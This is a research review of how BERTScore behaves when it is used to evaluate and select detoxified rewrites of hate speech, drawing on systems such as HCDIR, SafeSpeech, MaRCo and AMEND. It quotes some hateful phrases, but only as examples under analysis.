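BERTScore can rate a bad rewrite too high or a good one too low. A system that changed the nationality of the person under discussion could lose very little of its score, because one nationality is a close match for another. A person who rewrote an insulting sentence from scratch could do an excellent job and score badly. The metric is more reliable when most of the sentence is unchanged and the replacement is a near-synonym, as in a good text substitution.

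### Putting the original in the reference slot

Apart from the question pairs, all these tests compared a system's output with a correct answer written by a person. Zhang and colleagues describe BERTScore as a metric for evaluating text against "gold standard references". A perfect translation could reasonably score close to 1, and any difference from the reference might be a mistake.

*Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) reports the BERTScore between the original sentence and the rewrite as "meaning preservation". *DetoxLLM* (2024) also uses BERTScore to compare the input with the output, and uses BLEU to compare the output with a non-toxic reference. *LEWIS* (2021), which covers style transfer more generally, reports BERTScore against both the source and the reference. It calls the score against the source Self-BERTScore, which helps readers tell the two apart.

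A reference is usually a correct answer, but here it is the original, the text that has to change. In the example above, recall is an average over five words, one of which is "idiotic". The good rewrite gets 0.96 instead of 1 because it made the required change. Lower recall can therefore mean that the rewrite removed the insult or that it removed something worth keeping. The average doesn't show which, but the grid of token similarities shows which word lost its match.

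An unchanged copy of the source gets the highest score, so it is unclear what score a rewrite should aim for, as Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*. Their data shows how far the target can be from 1. They compared human rewrites of 80 sentences, from informal to formal English or the reverse, with rewrites of the same sentences by eight systems. Against the source, the human versions averaged a BERTScore of 0.605. All eight systems scored higher, from 0.646 to 0.880. Raters preferred five of the systems to the human versions on content, so part of the difference was deserved. But they rated the other three well below the human versions, even though those three also had higher BERTScores.

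Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2020), in *Style-transfer and Paraphrase*, compared originals with human rewrites in two tasks. In one, people had changed the formality of a sentence, and in the other they had reversed the opinion in a review. Annotators rated the similarity of meaning at 3.83 out of 5 for the formality pairs and only 2.68 for the reversed reviews. The average BERTScore was 0.92 for both. Random pairs scored between 0.82 and 0.85, so the metric did separate related sentences from unrelated ones. (The 0.605 above is probably a rescaled score, since with a baseline of 0.83 a raw 0.92 becomes about 0.53.)

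Evidence also supports comparing a rewrite with its original rather than with a human reference. In *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) scored the same paraphrases against both the input sentence and a human reference, then compared the scores with human ratings of quality. With BERT embeddings, BERTScore correlated slightly better with the human ratings when it used the input. On English tweets, the correlation was 0.491 using the input and 0.470 using the reference. On Chinese questions, it was 0.397 using the input and 0.332 using the reference.

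They then picked pairs of paraphrases whose wording was about equally far from the input's but which differed in meaning. On the English pairs, differences in BERTScore correlated at 0.785 with differences in the human ratings, compared with 0.067 for BLEU. This is the best support for the metric among these studies, because the test isolates meaning and uses the input as the reference. The result may make BERTScore look somewhat better than it is, since the researchers used another embedding model to decide which paraphrases differed in meaning.

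Comparing a paraphrase with the input worked better when its wording was closer to the input than to the reference, with a correlation of 0.277 against 0.162 on the tweets. When the wording was closer to the reference, comparing it with the reference worked better, at 0.284 against 0.191. Agreement with people also dropped sharply for the quarter of paraphrases that differed most from the input.

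Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the original is a reasonable reference when the rewrite stays close to it, as it normally does when a text substitution changes a word or two. Their results give less support for using the original when a hateful sentence needs complete rewording. Later tests on style transfer also give reason for caution. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) found that conclusions about these metrics change radically with the test data.

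Lai and colleagues do not specify what score a good rewrite should get, but they suggest scoring human references against their sources as a guide. For detoxification, an evaluator could compute BERTScore between the originals and their human rewrites in a dataset such as ParaDetox, using the same model and settings as for the system being tested. A system that scores far above the human rewrites may be changing too little.

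## Why can a sentence that is still hateful score high?

A system that changes too little may leave the hate in place, and BERTScore's formulas include nothing to detect it. BERTScore measures only how similar two texts are, gives a change and its reverse the same score, and averages over every word. Its embeddings also tend to place insults near other insults. These properties are mostly reasonable in a similarity measure, but they mean a hateful rewrite can score high even when the score is calculated correctly.

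### An unchanged copy always scores 1

BERTScore measures how similar a rewrite is to the original, but whether the rewrite is hateful depends on its own content and setting. An unchanged copy gets the maximum score whether the original is a call to violence or "the bus leaves at nine", so no threshold can separate hateful rewrites from harmless ones.

Whether a sentence is hateful can depend on its context. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, notes that hate speech in one context might be reclamation in another, as when members of a group adopt a hostile name for themselves. Quoting a hateful remark to object to it creates a similar problem. BERTScore compares the same two sentences in all these cases. A toxicity classifier given only the post has the same weakness, but it at least estimates a property of the post itself.

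### Making a sentence hateful scores the same as undoing it

F1 stays the same when the two sentences swap places, so a system that changed "these people are a nuisance" to "these people are vermin" would get the same F1 as one that did the reverse. Precision and recall don't help much separately either, since they differ here mainly because of the extra word "a".

The two directions have very different consequences for people. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, report that Facebook apologised after its translation service turned a West Bank man's "good morning" into "attack them", leading to his arrest. The two directions are also different tasks for a rewriting system. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, expected their CondBERT system to do badly at making clean text toxic, because rude words are easy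 to spot and usually have clean synonyms, while no particular words mark a sentence as neutral.

Weighted F1 is also symmetric if the idf weights come from a fixed collection of text. If they come from whichever sentences serve as references, swapping the candidates and references can change the score, but only because the two sets have different word frequencies.

### One word counts for little in a long sentence

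Suppose a system replaces one token of an original with n tokens. The unchanged tokens match at c, slightly below 1 because their context has changed, and the replaced token's best match is s. Recall is then:

R = [(n − 1) × c + s] ÷ n = c − (c − s) ÷ n

The replaced word can lower the score only by the difference between its similarity score and that of the other words, divided by the length of the sentence. The table uses invented values of c = 0.98 and s = 0.60, and rescales the results with the RoBERTa-large baseline of 0.8315.

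| Tokens in the original | Recall | Rescaled recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.967 | 0.81 |

With these values, a system that accepts any recall above 0.95 would accept every one-word replacement in a sentence of 13 tokens or more, whether the new word was polite or worse than the old one. Real RoBERTa-large matches are rarely as low as 0.60, so recall would usually fall less. The choice of replacement affects recall even less. A word that matches at 0.85 instead of 0.60 raises recall by 0.05 in a five-token sentence and by about 0.008 in a thirty-token one.

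Toxicity is spread much less evenly across tokens. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021) observes that a few tokens contribute disproportionately to a sentence's toxicity. Its method hides the most toxic tokens one at a time until a classifier's toxicity score for the sentence falls below 0.25. A token that carries nearly all the toxicity of a thirty-token sentence still has only a thirtieth of the weight in BERTScore's recall.

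Some damaging edits don't lower the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) lists one-word changes to translations found by an automated attack on BERTScore. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28%, and "This is waiting" to "These is waiting" raised it by 0.52%. The attack was designed to find such cases, and general rules based on them worked on only some sentences, so these examples don't show how common the problem is.

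Ordinary words alone can also produce a fair BERTScore. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) tests programs that recover language from brain recordings. Fixed outputs that did not depend on the recordings got non-trivial BERTScores, even though nearly all their words were wrong. The paper attributes this partly to short, common phrases that resemble almost any reference.

### An insult's neighbours include other insults

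Averaging limits how much a replaced insult can lower the score. The insult and its replacement may also match closely, because language models learn embeddings from context. People write "vermin" and "pests" in similar sentences, so a model may give the two words similar vectors. Those vectors don't necessarily reflect how much either word hurts.

Researchers who compile lists of insults have relied on this. *A Dictionary-based Approach to Racism Detection in Dutch Social Media* (2016) assumed that "similar insults are used in similar contexts" and added the five nearest words for each entry in its dictionary. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) describes adding 2,000 words to a list of 100 hateful German words in the same way. The resulting dictionary had an F1 of 75% (a measure of detection accuracy, unrelated to BERTScore), so the method worked but made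 many mistakes.

*Modeling Profanity and Hate Speech in Social Media with Semantic Subspaces* (Hahn, Ruiter and colleagues, 2021) looks at the neighbours of individual German insults. Most were misspellings or compounds of the same insult. Spelling explains some of this, because the paper's FastText vectors are built partly from sequences of letters. But it doesn't explain why one rude word for "mouth" had another, "Schnauze" ("snout"), among its neighbours.

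These three studies used one fixed vector per word, but Dale and colleagues found a similar tendency in BERT, whose embeddings depend on context. They steered the model towards non-toxic replacements, yet it "often predicts toxic words", apparently because the surrounding sentence influenced it more than the steering did. They then added a direct penalty for toxic words, which they found crucial for removing toxicity. Their finding concerns word prediction rather than similarity, but BERT learned its embeddings by predicting words.

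BERTScore can stay high even when a word is replaced by its opposite. Saadany and Orăsan changed single words in 100 restaurant reviews. In a sentence about pizza, changing "best" to "worst" gave a score of 0.86, while changing "crusted" to "layer" gave 0.90. Across the reviews, reversing the opinion lowered the average score by at most three points (out of 100) more than a harmless change did. They attribute this to antonyms such as "great" and "terrible" appearing in similar contexts. The metric did better on machine-translated English tweets, where its average fell steadily as sentiment errors increased. But some individual scores were still badly wrong. A translation that replaced "happiness" with "anger" scored 0.89, while one that kept the sentiment but turned "Sweetie" into "My love" scored 0.52.

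*ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models that turn a sentence into one vector. It compared each original sentence with a paraphrase and with a version that had one word replaced by its opposite, such as "more than a dozen" for "fewer than a dozen". In the five older models, the reversed sentence was usually closer to the original than the paraphrase was. The eight large language models also did poorly, and only LLaMA-2 could partly tell the two apart. A paraphrase changes more words than a single swap does, so dilution by the unchanged words probably explains some of this.

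For *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 10,500 harmful Arabic posts, producing 84,000 rewrites. Human assessors confirmed that the rewrites removed the harmful language and largely kept the meaning. Yet the average cosine similarity between a post and its rewrites was about 0.92 to 0.93, and a map of the embeddings showed "no clear separation" between harmful posts and clean ones. Dilution cannot explain this result because the changes were extensive, with average word edits equal to between 94% and 123% of the original's length. The similarity was measured with E5, a whole-sentence embedding, rather than BERTScore, and 0.93 is hard to interpret without the typical score for unrelated posts. El-Haj reasonably takes the overlap as a sign of preserved meaning, but it also means that readers can learn little about whether a text is harmful from its position on this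 map.

### "Vermin", "pests" and "nuisance"

Here are three rewrites of "these people are vermin", one of which is an unchanged copy. The scores for the "pests" rewrite use invented matches of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.85 for its four words, and the scores for the "nuisance" rewrite come from the earlier invented grid.

| Rewrite | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| these people are vermin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
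| these people are pests | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| these people are a nuisance | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.864 |

"Pests" dehumanises people just as "vermin" does, but it scores well above the milder "a nuisance". Part of the gap comes from the extra word "a". If the rewrite were "these people are nuisances", with the same match scores for the three shared words and 0.70 for the last, it would score 0.905, still lower than "pests".

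Real similarities may differ from these. But if the other matches are equal, "nuisances" can outscore "pests" only if its embedding is closer to that of "vermin". The evidence on shared contexts makes this unlikely. The problem is more serious when a system uses BERTScore to choose the replacement word, as Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) did in *HCDIR*.

"Nuisance" isn't a very good rewrite either, because it still condemns a whole group. A fairer sentence might say what some of the people had done, such as leaving rubbish on the stairs. That would need facts that the original does not contain, and the sentence would probably score even lower because it would share few words with the original.

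### When the hate is the message

So far the harm has been in one replaceable word. The invented sentence from earlier, "Nobody from that country deserves to live on our street", has no such word, because the harm is in the meaning of the whole sentence. A system could paraphrase it as "People from that country should find somewhere else to live", which is more polite but equally hostile. Even a perfect measure of meaning would give this paraphrase a high score, so the conflict between keeping the meaning and removing the harm is not specific to BERTScore.

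*MultiParaDetox* (2024) acknowledges that a rude text can be made neutral if its message is harmless, but that a text with an inherently toxic message can hardly be paraphrased without changing that message. The project therefore covered only explicit toxicity, and it calls for a more sophisticated definition of the task before anyone collects sentence pairs for sarcasm or racism. Protasov and colleagues describe their content score as penalising outputs that change the original meaning. When the message itself is hateful, such a score penalises the change that the rewrite needs to make.

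Instructions to rewriting systems contain the same conflict. El-Haj told the models to preserve each post's meaning, target, stance, sentiment and intent while removing insults, threats and dehumanising or discriminatory language. A rewrite can do both when the post is part of a quarrel between two people and the underlying complaint about someone's behaviour is legitimate. For example, a post that translates as "No, you are the dog, you pig" became "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner". But if the stance is that a group of people should not exist, no rewrite can follow both parts of the instruction.

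A rewrite that compromises between removing an attack and preserving meaning can fail at both. *Text Detoxification* (2025) prompts a language model to remove attacks while keeping the original meaning, and includes sample answers in the prompt. One sample input accuses the Catholic Church of welcoming unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people. The sample answer, "The church is full of unrighteous people", replaces this specific criticism with a blanket insult.

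More often, a system removes the rude word and leaves the rest. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a sentence whose writer demands to know the size of someone's breasts and promises to stop in return. The system changed only one word in ten, replacing a slang word with "breasts", so BERTScore would probably be close to 1 even though the intent survived. This is sexual harassment rather than group hatred, but the pattern is the same. The paper suggests "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop" as a better rewrite, which would match the original less closely because it drops the offensive question.

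To build a dataset from hate speech itself, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, gave GPT-4o mini 11,905 hateful posts to rewrite. It failed on 4,103 of them, and a second prompt recovered 474, which left 8,276 pairs and about 30% of the posts without a rewrite. The researchers suggest that texts the model keeps refusing may be meaningless or beyond repair, but it may refuse some texts just because they are offensive, so the 30% does not measure how much hate speech is impossible to rewrite.

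People also find some sentences impossible to rewrite. The *ParaDetox Dataset* page publishes the samples that its annotators marked "cannot rewrite". These would be a useful test for a detoxification system, since the right output may be no rewrite. If systems were forced to rewrite them, the system that kept the most of each sentence would get the highest average BERTScore.

### Can weighting or different embeddings repair the score?

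Weighting by idf reduces dilution because it gives a rare insult more weight. With the weights from the earlier invented test set, recall falls from 0.943 to 0.914 for "pests" and from 0.895 to 0.835 for "nuisance", so the gap in favour of the more hateful rewrite grows from about 0.05 to 0.08. When the hateful original is the reference, the extra weight increases the penalty for moving away from the insult. An unchanged copy still scores 1, since a weighted average of ones is 1.

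The weighting is more useful when the reference is a clean rewrite by a person. An insult left in the scored rewrite is then likely to be rare or absent among the references, so it gets a high weight, and its poor match lowers precision. But any unusual word also gets a high weight, so a harmless word like "umbrella" could lower precision as much as an insult.

Another option is to use embeddings trained on hate speech. *Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter* (2018) found that such training moved hate-related words closer together and other words further away. The resulting word clusters scored 35% higher on a measure of how compact and well separated they were. This helps a detector, but it could make a comparison with the original worse. In an invented example, if training raised the match between "vermin" and "pests" from 0.85 to 0.95 and lowered the match with "nuisance"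 from 0.70 to 0.50, recall would rise to 0.968 for "pests" and fall to 0.845 for "nuisance".

Hahn and colleagues removed profanity from word embeddings. They paired insults with neutral words, such as "man" or "person", and found the directions that best represented profanity. They then subtracted those directions from an insult's vector and took the nearest word as its replacement. Four annotators rated the original words 6.1 out of 10 for profanity and the replacements 1.9. For nouns describing people, however, the replacements scored only 2.8 out of 10 for similarity to the originals. Some other nearby words introduced new problems, such as "African" near an insult aimed at women.

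Using such embeddings in BERTScore could reduce the penalty for replacing an insult with a neutral word, but it would also make the score less sensitive to whether the insult was still there. With 90 training pairs, a simple classifier that used only the removed directions separated profane from neutral nouns for people with an F1 of 96%. But this classifier judges each word by itself, just as a toxicity classifier judges each text by itself. Any similarity measure that gives identical texts its highest score will give that score to an exact copy of a hateful text, whatever weights or embeddings it uses.

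### Is a high score evidence that the hate remains?

When the original is known to be hateful, a high score suggests that little has changed, which makes it more likely that the rewrite is still hateful. The score alone doesn't indicate whether the rewrite is hateful if nobody knows whether the original is.

Dale and colleagues' results on 10,000 highly toxic sentences fit this reasoning, although they measured similarity with whole-sentence embeddings, not BERTScore. Machine translation into French and back had the highest similarity to the originals, at 0.91, but a classifier rated only 6% of its outputs non-toxic. A general paraphrasing model came second, at 0.90, with 15% rated non-toxic. In the middle of the range, however, similarity predicted toxicity poorly. CondBERT and a paraphrasing system called STRAP both scored 0.69, yet 94% of CondBERT's outputs were non-toxic, compared with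 only 29% of STRAP's.

A high score is stronger evidence that a rewrite is still hateful when fewer clean rewrites also score high. As an invented example, suppose half of 1,000 rewrites are still hateful, and 80% of the hateful ones and 40% of the clean ones score above some threshold. Of the 600 high-scoring rewrites, 400 are hateful, so a high score raises the probability that a rewrite is hateful from 50% to 67%. If the system only replaces single words, good rewrites also stay close to their originals, so the shares scoring above the threshold might be 95% of hateful rewrites and 90% of clean ones. A high score then raises the probability only to about 51%. High scores are therefore the weakest evidence of remaining hate in text substitution, where BERTScore is otherwise most reliable.

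## What happens when BERTScore chooses the replacement words?

Evaluators usually compute BERTScore after a system has finished a rewrite. Singh and colleagues also use it to choose the rewrite in HCDIR, a 2023 system for comments in Indian languages. HCDIR generates several candidates and keeps the one most similar to the hateful original. This tends to favour the candidate closest to the insult, so any reduction in hate has to come from the earlier steps.

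### How HCDIR rewrites a comment

A classifier first predicts whether the comment is hateful or offensive. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers for Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, with accuracies between 0.84 and 0.92.

If the comment is hateful, HCDIR looks for the words behind the verdict using integrated gradients, a method for tracing a model's output back to parts of its input. The method starts from a blank text made of padding tokens and moves in small steps towards the embeddings of the real comment. At each step it computes a gradient, which is how much the predicted probability of hate would change if a number in the embeddings changed slightly. For a number that is b in the blank text and t in the comment:

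attribution ≈ (t − b) × average gradient over the steps

HCDIR averages the attributions within each token's embedding, then adds these averages together for any word the tokenizer has split. A positive result means the word moved the classifier's prediction towards "hateful".

HCDIR then masks the high-scoring words, and a BERT model proposes replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. The paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the abstract, HCDIR masks half of the hateful words, but in the algorithm it masks the five highest-scoring words. The main text describes 10 candidate sentences, but the algorithm has 20, with "maybe 10" in brackets. The paper also leaves unclear how HCDIR combines replacements when it masks several words, since three masks with 20 replacements each would allow 8,000 sentences rather than 20.

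Finally, HCDIR uses BERTScore to compare each candidate with the original text, which serves as the reference, and outputs the candidate with the highest score. Singh and colleagues do not specify whether the score is precision, recall or F1.

### Why the candidate nearest the insult wins

Suppose HCDIR masks "vermin" in "these people are vermin" and BERT proposes four replacements. The candidates differ only in their last word, so the ranking depends on how well that word matches "vermin". The similarities below are invented, and the first three words match as they did in the earlier "pests" example.

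| Filler | Match with "vermin" | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| vermin | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| pests | 0.85 | 0.943 |
| nuisances | 0.70 | 0.905 |
| neighbours | 0.60 | 0.880 |

BERT might well propose "vermin" itself, because it tends to predict words that people often use in the same context. The published algorithm does not exclude the original word. If BERT proposes that word, the algorithm selects the unchanged comment, because it scores 1.

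A longer sentence would shrink the gaps between these scores but not change their order. HCDIR uses only the order, so it would choose "pests" over "nuisances" even if "pests" scored only 0.001 higher.

It therefore matters whether there are 10 or 20 candidates. The 10 most probable fillers are also among the top 20, so the most similar filler in the longer list is at least as close to the original as the most similar one in the shorter list. As an extreme invented case, suppose that each filler independently has a 10% chance of being hateful and that hateful fillers always match the insult best. A random choice would be hateful 10% of the time. The most similar candidate would be hateful 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time with 10 candidates and 88% of the time with 20. Real hateful fillers won't always match best, so the effect should be smaller.

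Choosing the most similar word helps preserve the writer's meaning. "Nuisances", for example, keeps more of the complaint than "neighbours". If all the candidates were harmless, the most similar one would often be a good choice, but BERTScore doesn't measure whether they are. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it "doesn't explicitly gauge the 'hatefulness' of a sentence", and that a highly probable filler does not always reduce the hate.

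### What the human ratings support

Singh and colleagues asked three graduate students from different departments to rate 40 of the rewrites from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the hate was completely gone. The students' average ratings were 4.1, 4.2 and 3.8, and the reported correlation between annotators was 0.86. These good ratings suggest that masking likely insults and filling the gaps often works.

Singh and colleagues don't show that BERTScore chose well. They don't compare it with another selection rule, such as taking BERT's most probable filler or picking a candidate at random. They also have no ratings of meaning or fluency, so a rewrite that removed the writer's point along with the insult could still get a 5. The abstract mentions an automatic evaluation with BERTScore, but the paper contains no BERTScore values for the rewrites. It also contains no classifier results for them, although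 the researchers had already trained suitable classifiers.

The sample may have been easier than average too. The students also helped test how well HCDIR finds hateful words, using 40 sentences in which it had detected at most three such words. Singh and colleagues say the set-up for the rewrites was the same. If that included the limit of three, the ratings leave out comments full of insults, which HCDIR handles badly.

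In the word-finding test, each student picked the three most hateful words in a sentence. Their overlap with HCDIR's choices was 0.5, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of different words across both lists. Two lists of three words that share two score 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so HCDIR and a student differed on roughly one word per sentence. Singh and colleagues consider this similar to human performance, which seems generous without a figure for how well the students agreed with each other. In the published examples, HCDIR selected the Hindi words for "in", "brotherhood" and "girls", which the human annotations leave out. Masking "girls" could change whom the comment is about without removing any hate.

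### Where HCDIR fails

When a comment contains many insults, HCDIR often misses some of them. The missed words remain in every candidate, so choosing between candidates cannot remove them.

It also often fails when a hateful word comes at the start of a sentence. One Hindi comment aimed two insults, including an abusive word for a prostitute, at somebody who was giving the city of Gorakhpur a bad name. The rewrite opened with "dalal team". "Dalal" can mean a broker or a pimp, and Singh and colleagues count the result as still hateful. They don't explain why position matters. One possible reason is that BERT has context on only one side of the first word.

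Several hateful words close together also cause problems. In another example, an obscene offer to relieve someone's "itch" became an offer to relieve their "pain", with an obscenity still in it. Neighbouring masks leave BERT with less context, and any insult that HCDIR has not masked may steer BERT towards similar words. Either could have caused the failure before BERTScore was used. Singh and colleagues do not publish the rejected candidates, so readers cannot tell whether a cleaner one was available.

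### Checking the winner with a classifier

Members of the same team later added a check for hate in *SafeSpeech* (Ghosh, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The system keeps the basic method, choosing the candidate with the highest BERTScore out of 10, and then runs the hate classifier on it. If the classifier still labels it hateful, the system masks and replaces more words, for up to five rounds.

In a Bengali example, the original is three words long, with an insult on either side of "Bangladeshi". The first round replaced an insult with "one", and the second replaced the other insult with "definitely". The result, "Definitely a Bangladeshi one", passed the classifier but kept little of the original content except the nationality.

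The check is an improvement because the system no longer has to output the candidate with the highest BERTScore when it is hateful. But BERTScore still chooses within each round, so the system can reject "pests" without ever trying "nuisances" from the same list. It could instead classify all 10 candidates and use BERTScore only on those that pass. The classifier is also not an independent test, since the system masks the words the classifier relied on. A rewrite might pass because those words are gone, even if it is still hostile.

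More rounds can also make the text worse. In one example, SafeSpeech correctly replaced a hateful word in the first round, but in a later round it misidentified an ordinary word as hateful and replaced it with a hateful one. This may be partly because the team further trained the language model on datasets that include hateful comments.

Ghosh and colleagues report BERTScores of 0.96 to 0.99 between the originals and the final rewrites. The scores are high partly because the system picked the highest-scoring candidate in each round. The human ratings have the same averages, sample size and correlation as HCDIR's, so they appear to be the same ratings reused. If so, they can't show whether the extra check helped.

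*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* describes a similar check in a system that rewrites whole sentences. If the output's probability of being toxic is above 0.5 according to a classifier, the system rewrites it again.

### Removing profanity before looking for a neighbour

Another approach is to change what counts as similar, as Hahn and colleagues did by removing profanity from an insult's vector before looking for its nearest neighbour. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to identify a "profanity subspace" from just ten word pairs. The new vector is:

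ŵ = (w − S) ÷ ‖w − S‖

Here w is the insult's vector, and S is the part of it that lies in the profanity subspace. Dividing by the length scales the result back to length 1.

An invented example with two numbers per word, the first for "person" and the second for "profanity", shows why removing the profanity changes an insult's nearest neighbour. One insult is (0.6, 0.8), a second insult is (0.5, 0.87) and the neutral word "man" is (1, 0). The first insult has a cosine of 0.99 with the second and 0.60 with "man". Setting its profanity number to zero leaves (0.6, 0), which scales to (1, 0). Its cosine is then 0.50 with the second insult and 1 with "man".

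The overall fall in rated profanity, from 6.1 to 1.9 out of 10, hides differences between types of word:

| Words replaced | Profanity before | Profanity after | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns for people | 6.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Other nouns | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Verbs and adjectives | 5.4 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

Nouns for people lost the most profanity and ended up least similar to the originals. Hahn and colleagues suggest that annotators were reluctant to treat a slur and a neutral word as equivalents. That seems plausible, and also a reason not to aim for maximum similarity, because replacing an insult with "man" or "woman" removes the contempt that was part of its meaning.

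The method ignores the rest of the sentence when it chooses a replacement, because each word has one fixed vector. One German swear word had "schrecklich" ("horrible") as its new nearest neighbour, which is a good substitute. But the next three neighbours meant "evidently", "hardly" and "sisterly", apparently because they also contain the letters "sch".

### Penalising toxic fillers

CondBERT, the 2021 system by Dale and colleagues, is closer to HCDIR because it also uses BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence. It identifies toxic words using the weights of a simple classifier trained on toxic and non-toxic text, then reranks BERT's suggestions by how similar their embeddings are to that of the original word. Unlike HCDIR, it also lowers the score of any replacement that is toxic according to the word weights, which counts against toxic synonyms that score well on similarity. CondBERT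 can also replace one word with several, which helps when no single polite word fits.

A penalty based on word weights works only for words that the classifier has learned to treat as toxic. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* gives an example in which CondBERT missed an ableist slur. In another, a racist remark alluded to slavery by mentioning cotton picking, and CondBERT kept the allusion because no single word revealed it. Dale and colleagues' other system, ParaGeDi, paraphrases whole sentences but also kept the allusion.

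HCDIR could use a similar penalty by subtracting a weighted toxicity score from each candidate's BERTScore. In the "vermin" example, the BERTScore for "pests" is about 0.0375 higher than for "nuisances". If a classifier gave them toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.4 (also invented), any weight above 0.0375 ÷ 0.5 = 0.075 would reverse the order. In a 30-token sentence, the gap would shrink to 0.005, and a weight just over 0.01 would be enough. So even a small penalty can change which single-word replacement HCDIR picks, provided the classifier gives the candidates different toxicity scores.

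### Recent systems that select by both criteria

*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites whole sentences in Tatar. Three trained versions of a rewriting model each produce 60 candidates. A toxicity classifier scores all 180 for non-toxicity, and a sentence-embedding model called LaBSE scores them for similarity to the original. The system then picks the candidate with the best combined score, to avoid both leftover toxicity and needless changes of meaning.

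On the Tatar data from the 2025 detoxification competition, 98.2% of Tatoxa's outputs were non-toxic, and their average similarity to the originals was 0.859. Deleting listed toxic words gave a higher similarity, 0.896, but only 77.7% of those outputs were non-toxic. Tatoxa's overall score of 0.695 was the best of the automatic systems tested, while the human rewrites scored 0.825. Alimova and colleagues used LaBSE, and apparently the same toxicity classifier, for both selection and evaluation, so the results probably overstate Tatoxa's performance somewhat.

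Adding scores together can also reward a rewrite on a completely different topic, so Wang sets minimum scores in AMEND before ranking the candidates. A language model, prompted differently for each task, writes candidates in three styles and scores them for toxicity (T), meaning (S) and fluency (F). Candidates need at least 0.72 for meaning and 0.70 for fluency. AMEND ranks those that pass by:

0.55 × (1 − T) + 0.30 × S + 0.15 × F

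The table applies this formula to four candidates with invented scores.

| Candidate | T | S | F | Weighted score | Passes the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| these people are vermin | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.505 | yes |
| these people are pests | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.518 | yes |
| these people are a nuisance | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.693 | yes |
| the weather is lovely today | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.715 | no |

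Choosing by similarity alone would return the original unchanged, and choosing by the weighted score alone would return the weather. AMEND's method picks "a nuisance", the most sensible of the four.

Wang tested this selection on 100 ParaDetox sentences, using a small language model. It achieved a joint score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single style. The joint score combines the absence of listed toxic words, word overlap with a human reference and a simple fluency check. Unlike Tatoxa's evaluation, this one did not reuse the scores that had selected the rewrites, but its word list cannot detect hate expressed in ordinary words. In 57% of cases, the selected rewrite came from the minimal-edit style, and in only 7% from the full paraphrase.

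AMEND has no maximum for toxicity, so it would choose "pests" if "a nuisance" were missing from the table. The better version, AMEND Lite, tries once more when toxic phrases remain, and accepts the new rewrite only if it reduces the toxicity or the number of toxic phrases. This avoids a problem with the earlier version, which could keep revising. In one case, the text's toxicity score rose from 0.08 after the first round to 0.78 after the second. On another 100 sentences, about 88% of AMEND Lite's outputs contained no listed toxic word, compared with 82% for the earlier version.

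AMEND's minimum meaning score can also block harmless rewrites when the message itself is hateful. With an accurate meaning score, AMEND would reject any rewrite of "Nobody from that country deserves to live on our street" that dropped the hostility, and could accept a polite paraphrase that kept it. If every candidate failed, AMEND would accept none. That is safer than forcing a rewrite only if the system then withholds the original message.

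## Do similarity and toxicity come apart in published results?

Unlike the HCDIR paper, several others report both BERTScore and a measure of toxicity for the same rewrites. In most of them, the system that stays closest to the originals does not produce the least toxic rewrites. The size of the gap depends on the data and how the researchers measured toxicity.

### Three systems on subtle hate

MaRCo, a system from 2022, finds and replaces toxic words by comparing two language models, one trained on a million non-toxic comments and the other on 100,000 toxic ones. It hides each word in turn and compares the two models' predictions for the gap. If they differ strongly, MaRCo masks the word. A third, general model then writes the sentence again, with an adjusted score for each possible next word:

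new score = general model's score + α₁ × non-toxic model's score − α₂ × toxic model's score

The constants α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the two models influence the result. MaRCo can fill a gap with several words or none, and it can restore the original word if the models don't steer the result away from it.

*Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* compares MaRCo with CondBERT and ParaGeDi on three English test sets. The sets contain 298 quotations from a blog about microaggressions, 114 offensive posts from a Reddit forum on the same subject, and 2,011 sentences from DynaHate, which people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. Toxicity is the average Perspective API score, from 0 to 1.

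| | Blog: BERTScore | Blog: toxicity | Reddit: BERTScore | Reddit: toxicity | DynaHate: BERTScore | DynaHate: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | 1 | 0.272 | 1 | 0.344 | 1 | 0.578 |
| CondBERT | 0.964 | 0.148 | 0.961 | 0.190 | 0.950 | 0.293 |
| MaRCo | 0.954 | 0.141 | 0.946 | 0.186 | 0.936 | 0.277 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.929 | 0.172 | 0.923 | 0.192 | 0.912 | 0.323 |

The paper leaves the BERTScore of the unedited originals blank, but a copy would win every BERTScore column with nearly twice CondBERT's toxicity.

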